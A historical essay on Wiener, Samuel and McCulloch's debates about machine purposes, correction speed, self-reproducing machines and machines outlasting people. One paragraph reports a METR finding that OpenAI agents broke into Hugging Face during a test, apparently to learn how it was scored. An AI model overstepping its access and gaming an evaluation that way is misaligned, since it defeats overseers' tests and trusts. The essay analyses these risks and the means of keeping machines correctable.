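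More feedback inside the factory would not help by itself. A machine whose goal is maximum output might correct every jam and shortage efficiently, and the pile of unsold goods would grow faster. The machine needs information about sales and a goal that takes sales into account. Otherwise, the owner needs that information in time to act on it.

In "Managing frontier AI risk" (November 2026), OpenAI reported that a central system can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of a halt order. The six months in Wiener's example come before such an order is given.

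Wiener thought similar trouble arises whenever two controllers work at very different speeds, including when the person is the faster one. He wrote that 50 years in the history of science are like a day in the life of an individual. A scientist therefore sees only a small part of what the work will lead to, and has to keep asking whether it still serves its intended purpose. Wiener concluded that it is not always best to use new powers as fast as possible, but he gave no rule for deciding when the pace is too fast.

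### Does the machine need a will?

Samuel published a refutation in Science in September 1960. "A machine is not a genie," he wrote (quoted in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*). He argued that a machine does not work by magic, has no will, and, apart from the occasional malfunction, produces only what people have put into it. In his view, any intentions it seems to have are the programmer's, or "subsidiary intentions" that follow from them by rules the programmer laid down. He argued that anyone who believes otherwise must believe either in magic or that the human will is an illusion. Two years later, in *Artificial Intelligence* (Samuel, 1962), he called the field "neither a myth nor a threat to man".

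Wiener answered that people can build something into a machine without foreseeing it. Samuel's own program is a good example. He wrote the procedure for changing the weights, so in his sense every new set of weights came from him, but he had to let the program play to find out what they would be. Samuel was right about where a machine's behaviour comes from, but this does not show that anyone can predict that behaviour, which was the subject of Wiener's warning.

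By allowing for "subsidiary intentions", Samuel also concedes most of what Wiener's warning requires. If the programmer intends to make as many bottles as possible, then carrying on when the warehouse is full is a subsidiary intention, and it is the one that ruins the owner. Wiener also doesn't have to choose, as Samuel claims, between magic and an illusory will. Under the definition of purpose that Wiener and his colleagues published in 1943, a homing torpedo has a purpose even if it has no will.

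Wiener's central warning therefore applies even if machines have no will of their own: a machine may effectively pursue a goal that differs from what people want, and people may find out too late. In a 1952 paper that Samuel quotes, Wiener had already denied that machines threaten people with an independent will, and described the danger as "a material embodiment of our own stupidities and shortcomings".

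METR (August 2026), an independent evaluator of AI systems, investigated OpenAI agents that had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face during a test. It found that their main motive seemed to be learning how the test was scored. We can describe this as pursuing a score, as in the war game, without deciding whether the agents have a will. The agents went further than Wiener's war machine, which takes the scoring rules as given.

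Wiener did change his view of the larger danger. In 1954 he had advised readers not to take the Victorian novelist Samuel Butler, who imagined machines conquering mankind, too seriously. By 1960 he was criticising people who dismissed Butler's prediction, and in the preface to the second edition of *Cybernetics* he wrote that the social dangers he had warned of had "risen well above the horizon". Arthur Samuel preferred Wiener's views of 1952. Looking back in 1981, he thought that Wiener had developed "an almost paranoid obsession" with automation and that his fears had proved "largely unjustified", since computers had done so much good. That record counts against anyone who expected disaster by 1981. It has less bearing on Wiener's 1960 argument about machines too fast for their owners to correct, because someone could have stopped most of those computers in time.

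## Machines that reproduce and outlast people: the two men in the 1960s

McCulloch and Wiener both thought that machines could reproduce. If they can, a machine's purposes may outlive the person who gave it those purposes. In 1962 McCulloch told an interviewer that machines might outlive the human race. Wiener wrote about machine reproduction in 1964, in a short book on religion and ethics whose later chapters discuss what people should refuse to hand over to machines.

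### A machine that builds its own kind

McCulloch took his scheme from John von Neumann, who presented it in September 1948 at the Hixon Symposium, a meeting in California on the brain. In his 1952 paper on ethical robots, McCulloch wrote that a complex enough machine can make something at least as complex as itself, while simple machines can only make simpler things, as a pin-making machine makes pins. Most people assume that all machines have this limit.

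Von Neumann's machine has a general computer, an assembler that picks up parts from its surroundings and joins them, and a device that copies tape. It carries a tape with instructions for building all three.

1. The computer reads the tape and directs the assembler, which builds a new computer, a new assembler and a new copier.
2. The copier duplicates the tape mark by mark.
3. The old machine puts the duplicate into the new one and lets it go.

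If the tape had to describe the whole machine, including the tape itself, it would need a description of that description, and so on without end. The copier avoids this because it can duplicate the marks on the tape without interpreting them.

A tape that lacks the instructions for reproduction produces a simpler, sterile machine. Any other change to the tape passes to all the machine's descendants. McCulloch added that such a machine can learn, so it could build others "better adapted to its environment". His claim goes beyond the scheme, which shows that a machine can build something more complex but not how it would recognise an improvement. To do that, the machine needs a test of success, which can be survival, as in natural selection, or a test supplied by a builder.

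McCulloch then applied the idea to people. Two colleagues had told him that the machine's specification would need about as much information as a full-sized protein molecule can carry, and he took this to be the smallest molecule able to reproduce. He suggested that man might also descend from simpler robots, "back to the primordial slime". The chemistry was soon out of date, since in 1953 James Watson and Francis Crick proposed a structure for DNA that explained how it could be copied. His suggestion could still hold, but it depends on a very broad meaning of "robot", and if that includes every mechanism that reproduces, he was restating Darwin in engineering terms.

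Such a plan can leave out a great deal. In *Why the Mind Is in the Head*, his own talk at the Hixon Symposium, McCulloch cited Wiener's calculation that human chromosomes can carry at most one volume of the *Encyclopaedia Britannica*. That would specify the connections of 10,000 neurons, but McCulloch put the number in the brain at 10 billion. Wiener's estimate was far too low, but the genome is still much too small to list every connection. McCulloch concluded that people inherit only the general layout of the brain and that chance, including experience, determines the rest.

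### Copying a machine from its responses

Wiener proposed a different method. In *God and Golem, Inc.* (1964), he distinguished a pictorial image, which looks like the original, from an operative image, which does what the original does. Pygmalion's statue was only a pictorial image until the gods brought it to life. Wiener wanted to make an operative image of a "black box", a machine that nobody can open.

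The first step is to feed the black box random electrical noise, as Wiener advised during the war for captured enemy devices. Given enough time, random noise will come close to any signal, so the box's responses to noise also show how it would respond to any other signal. The second step is to feed the same noise to a "white box", a bank of simple circuits whose structure is known, each with a dial that sets how much it contributes. The apparatus multiplies each circuit's output by the black box's output and averages the product over time.

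Wiener chose circuits for which the product of any two different outputs averages zero and the square of each output averages one. The average for each circuit is then the right setting for its dial. Suppose, with invented numbers, there are only two circuits, P and Q, and the black box behaves like 3P − 2Q, though nobody knows this yet.

| Moment | P | Q | Black box | P × black box | Q × black box |
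|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | −1 | 5 | 5 | −5 |
| 3 | −1 | 1 | −5 | 5 | −5 |
| 4 | −1 | −1 | −1 | 1 | 1 |
| Average | | | | **3** | **−2** |

The averages recover the 3 and the −2. The apparatus can turn the dials by itself, and the white box then behaves like the black one and can serve as the original for another copy. Small copying errors also pass to later copies. Wiener's machines therefore had heredity and variation, which natural selection requires, but something outside the machines would still have to do the selecting.

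Wiener offered the method only as a proof that machines can reproduce, and he said that living things certainly do it differently. Von Neumann's machine builds a new body out of parts, whereas Wiener's needs an existing blank white box. The black box must also behave steadily. A learning machine might change during the test, which would make it hard to copy. Learning machines were the kind that worried Wiener most.

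### Machines "standing on our shoulders"

In the documentary *The Living Machine* (1962), McCulloch told an interviewer that machines might survive man, and that they would then carry on in the general direction man would have taken if he could. "So to speak, the machines would be standing on our shoulders," he said.

McCulloch had in mind machines unlike the computers of 1962. Most of those worked one step at a time, so one mistake spoiled everything after it. Others ran the same calculation in several channels and waited until the results agreed. He called the brain "anastomotic", like a river delta where water from all its sources mixes. It keeps working while thousands of its neurons die each day, and McCulloch guessed that he had lost at least a tenth of the big cells in his own cerebellum. A machine that was going to outlast people would have to tolerate similar losses.

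The interviewer thought that such machines would have no purpose once people had gone. McCulloch replied that "they would be purposeful", and by the 1943 definition he was right, because a governor keeps correcting an engine's speed after the person who set it has left. When the interviewer asked whether the world would be missing anything important, McCulloch brought up the dinosaurs, which had been important too. He said that, judging from what we know of the sun and other stars, man would not survive forever, and that something else would come, possibly something man had made.

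The sun's end is a poor argument for machines replacing people in the next few centuries, because the sun should last about another five billion years. McCulloch also gave no reason to expect the machines to keep going in the same direction. His ethical machine gets its rules from whoever it plays with, and once people were gone, it could play only against other machines.

The interviewer then pointed to McCulloch's two grandchildren and said he could not see a machine ever feeling about its creatures the way McCulloch felt about the children. "Why not?" McCulloch asked. He was certain that if he felt something, there was a mechanism that could do it. He thought a machine could do it too if he could describe what he felt finitely and unambiguously. He admitted that nobody could yet write such a description, because the logic of relations was still defective.

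This is a good reply to someone who thinks that no machine could feel affection, but it gives no reason to think that builders would take the trouble to include it. McCulloch pointed to another difficulty in a late essay on the evolution of the brain. He described a premature baby kept in an incubator under constant light, fed and changed by a masked nurse. Such a child, he wrote, may never smile at anyone or treat a human being differently from an inanimate thing. If human affection depends on early contact with people, a machine might need an upbringing as well as the right circuits.

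### Was McCulloch an optimist?

Fourteen years before the film, on 22 September 1948, the Brooklyn Daily Eagle presented McCulloch as an alarmist in a story headlined "Warns Machines May Some Day Take Over The World". Afflictor's *Old Print Article* reproduces the story. The date suggests that it arose from the Hixon Symposium, and McCulloch's talk there is the best guide to what he meant.

McCulloch opened the talk by saying that engines had replaced muscles and that machines would now replace brains, which "threatens us, the thinkers, with technological unemployment". He thought competition would force people to help these machines evolve, but he described no revolt. He also thought the machines had a long way to go. Vacuum tubes were a thousand times as fast as neurons, so ten million tubes might match a brain, but he estimated that it would take all of Niagara Falls to power them and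 the whole river to cool them. He ended by saying that robots did not have the joy of creating ideals.

Two years later he told a reporter that human brains had been shrinking since Cro-Magnon times, and suggested sardonically that nature might be responding to a society in which individuals needed them less (Time's *The Thinking Machine*). The magazine's writer, not McCulloch, then asked whether machines would one day rule. It is hard to know how literally to take McCulloch's remarks. Marvin Minsky, a founder of artificial intelligence research who travelled with him, remembered him addressing six or seven psychologists as though he were "talking to the whole world" (Web of Stories' *Warren McCulloch*).

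McCulloch wrote his late essay on the brain without this playfulness. He called man a "killer ape" who had upset evolution. He listed poisons from fossil fuels, ruined forests, polluted oceans and a population explosion that would reach its crisis within the lifetime of children already born. Economic competition, he wrote, "can only hurry us along".

"Optimist" therefore describes only part of what he thought. He was confident that people could build minds and calm about the idea that those minds might replace us, but he did not promise that people would be safe. The remedy he proposed in the essay was for people to learn to modify their own genes and become more intelligent, though he doubted there was enough time.

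### When nobody can say who has won

Competition and war were also the areas where Wiener expected learning machines to go most badly wrong. In *God and Golem, Inc.*, he defined learning as changing how one acts to do better by some criterion, so a machine without a criterion cannot learn. Checkers has a perfect criterion, since even a child can tell who has won. Wiener contrasted it with the croquet game in *Alice in Wonderland*, where the balls are hedgehogs that keep unrolling and the Queen changes the rules as she pleases.

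Wiener thought the economy was uncomfortably like the Queen's croquet game in *Alice in Wonderland*, because its rules changed in important ways every ten years or so. Figures for steel production, for example, change their meaning whenever an invention alters how people make or use steel. A machine that had learned from 20 years of such figures might have learned rules that no longer applied.

War games have the same fault, and Wiener repeated the saying that good generals fight the last war and bad ones the war before that. No war had been fought with atomic weapons on both sides, so there was no earlier example to go by. He suspected that the people who guessed the least damage would be the ones who looked patriotic.

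A learning machine can adapt when the rules change, as people do, if the change lowers its score. But a score that measures the wrong thing may keep rising, and the machine cannot detect the mistake from the score alone.

Wiener did not think safety devices solved this problem, because they are of little use against a danger nobody has recognised. An engineer can design a pump to fail by emptying itself instead of exploding because the engineer already knows that pumps can explode.

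Wiener argued that people had got by with half-considered goals because they lacked the power to carry them very far. His example came from a dinner at which several doctors, one of them a Nobel laureate, discussed curing old age. Wiener found the idea terrifying, though it seemed consoling at first. If doctors could prolong every life indefinitely, almost every death would become somebody's decision, and doctors could no longer use "prolong life" as a guide to what to do.

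### People who would rather not decide

Wiener put much of the blame on people he called gadget worshipers. They admired machines for their speed and accuracy, but he thought many of them also had a less respectable motive: to escape responsibility for a dangerous decision. He compared them to castaways who draw lots to choose whom to eat, and to a firing squad whose members know some rifles hold blanks. He predicted that an official who started an atomic war would ease his conscience in the same way.

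Some bosses also prefer machines to human subordinates because a machine never answers back or gives them a questioning glance. Wiener called using great powers for base purposes the moral equivalent of sorcery. Modern (2022), in *Bad Brains*, reads Wiener's book as an attempt to rationalise religion through cybernetics. Wiener's aim was more modest. He claimed only "limited analogies" and admitted that he was doing violence to religion by forcing it into his terms. The argument about responsibility does not depend on these analogies.

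Wiener's policy was to give people and computers the work that suits each. The computers of his day were fast and uniform but nearly useless with vague ideas, which the brain handles well in poems and paintings. He also assumed that human purposes come first.

Wiener's main example was translation. A translation is judged by whether its readers get the same impression as readers of the original, and he did not believe that linguists would soon reduce this to rules. One check is to have one machine translate from English into Danish and a second, independent machine translate the result back. Wiener called this check necessary but not sufficient. For example, if the first machine renders the bank of a river with the Danish word for a bank that holds money, the second will return "bank", and the English reader will not notice the error.

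Wiener wanted an expert translator to act as critic of a translating machine, teaching it as a schoolteacher teaches pupils and choosing among the versions it offered. Perhaps the machine would eventually learn enough to need only an occasional refresher course. In medicine, he thought a machine might pick out signs for the doctor to consider, but that a machine that completed diagnoses by a closed, permanent policy would sooner or later cause many deaths. He objected to the policy being permanent, so a more accurate machine would not remove his objection unless somebody kept checking the policy.

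The remedy has two weaknesses. A critic who wants to escape responsibility can approve whatever the machine produces, and Wiener had just argued that many people want to escape it. The remedy also requires an expert, and he reminded readers that there are no experts on atomic war.

### "Intellectual laziness"

Wiener repeated the charge in *Machines Smarter Than Men?*, an interview U.S. News & World Report published on 24 February 1964, about three weeks before he died. Asked whether computers might get the upper hand, he said there was definitely a danger and that it was "essentially intellectual laziness". If people let machines become smarter than themselves, he said, the result would be suicide, not assassination. He guessed that people used computers intelligently in about 10% of cases, and he thought they often bought a machine to supply "intelligence that isn't there".

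Wiener still expected machines to take many more jobs, and he thought society should respond by no longer valuing people by the jobs they do. For nuclear weapons, he wanted systems that would show the results of pushing the button in many different circumstances and "tell us when not to push the button".

The interviewer asked whether it was too late to stop automation. Wiener said that nobody could take back the knowledge, any more than Adam and Eve could after eating the fruit. But he said people could still hold back from using it, as they had more than once before, and that those who make a new weapon do not have to use it immediately.

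Laziness explains less than Wiener's 1960 argument did. A machine that acts too fast for anyone to correct can defeat people who are trying as hard as they can. More effort would not save the slow-reacting driver in Wiener's earlier example, who would have to drive more slowly or leave the car at home.
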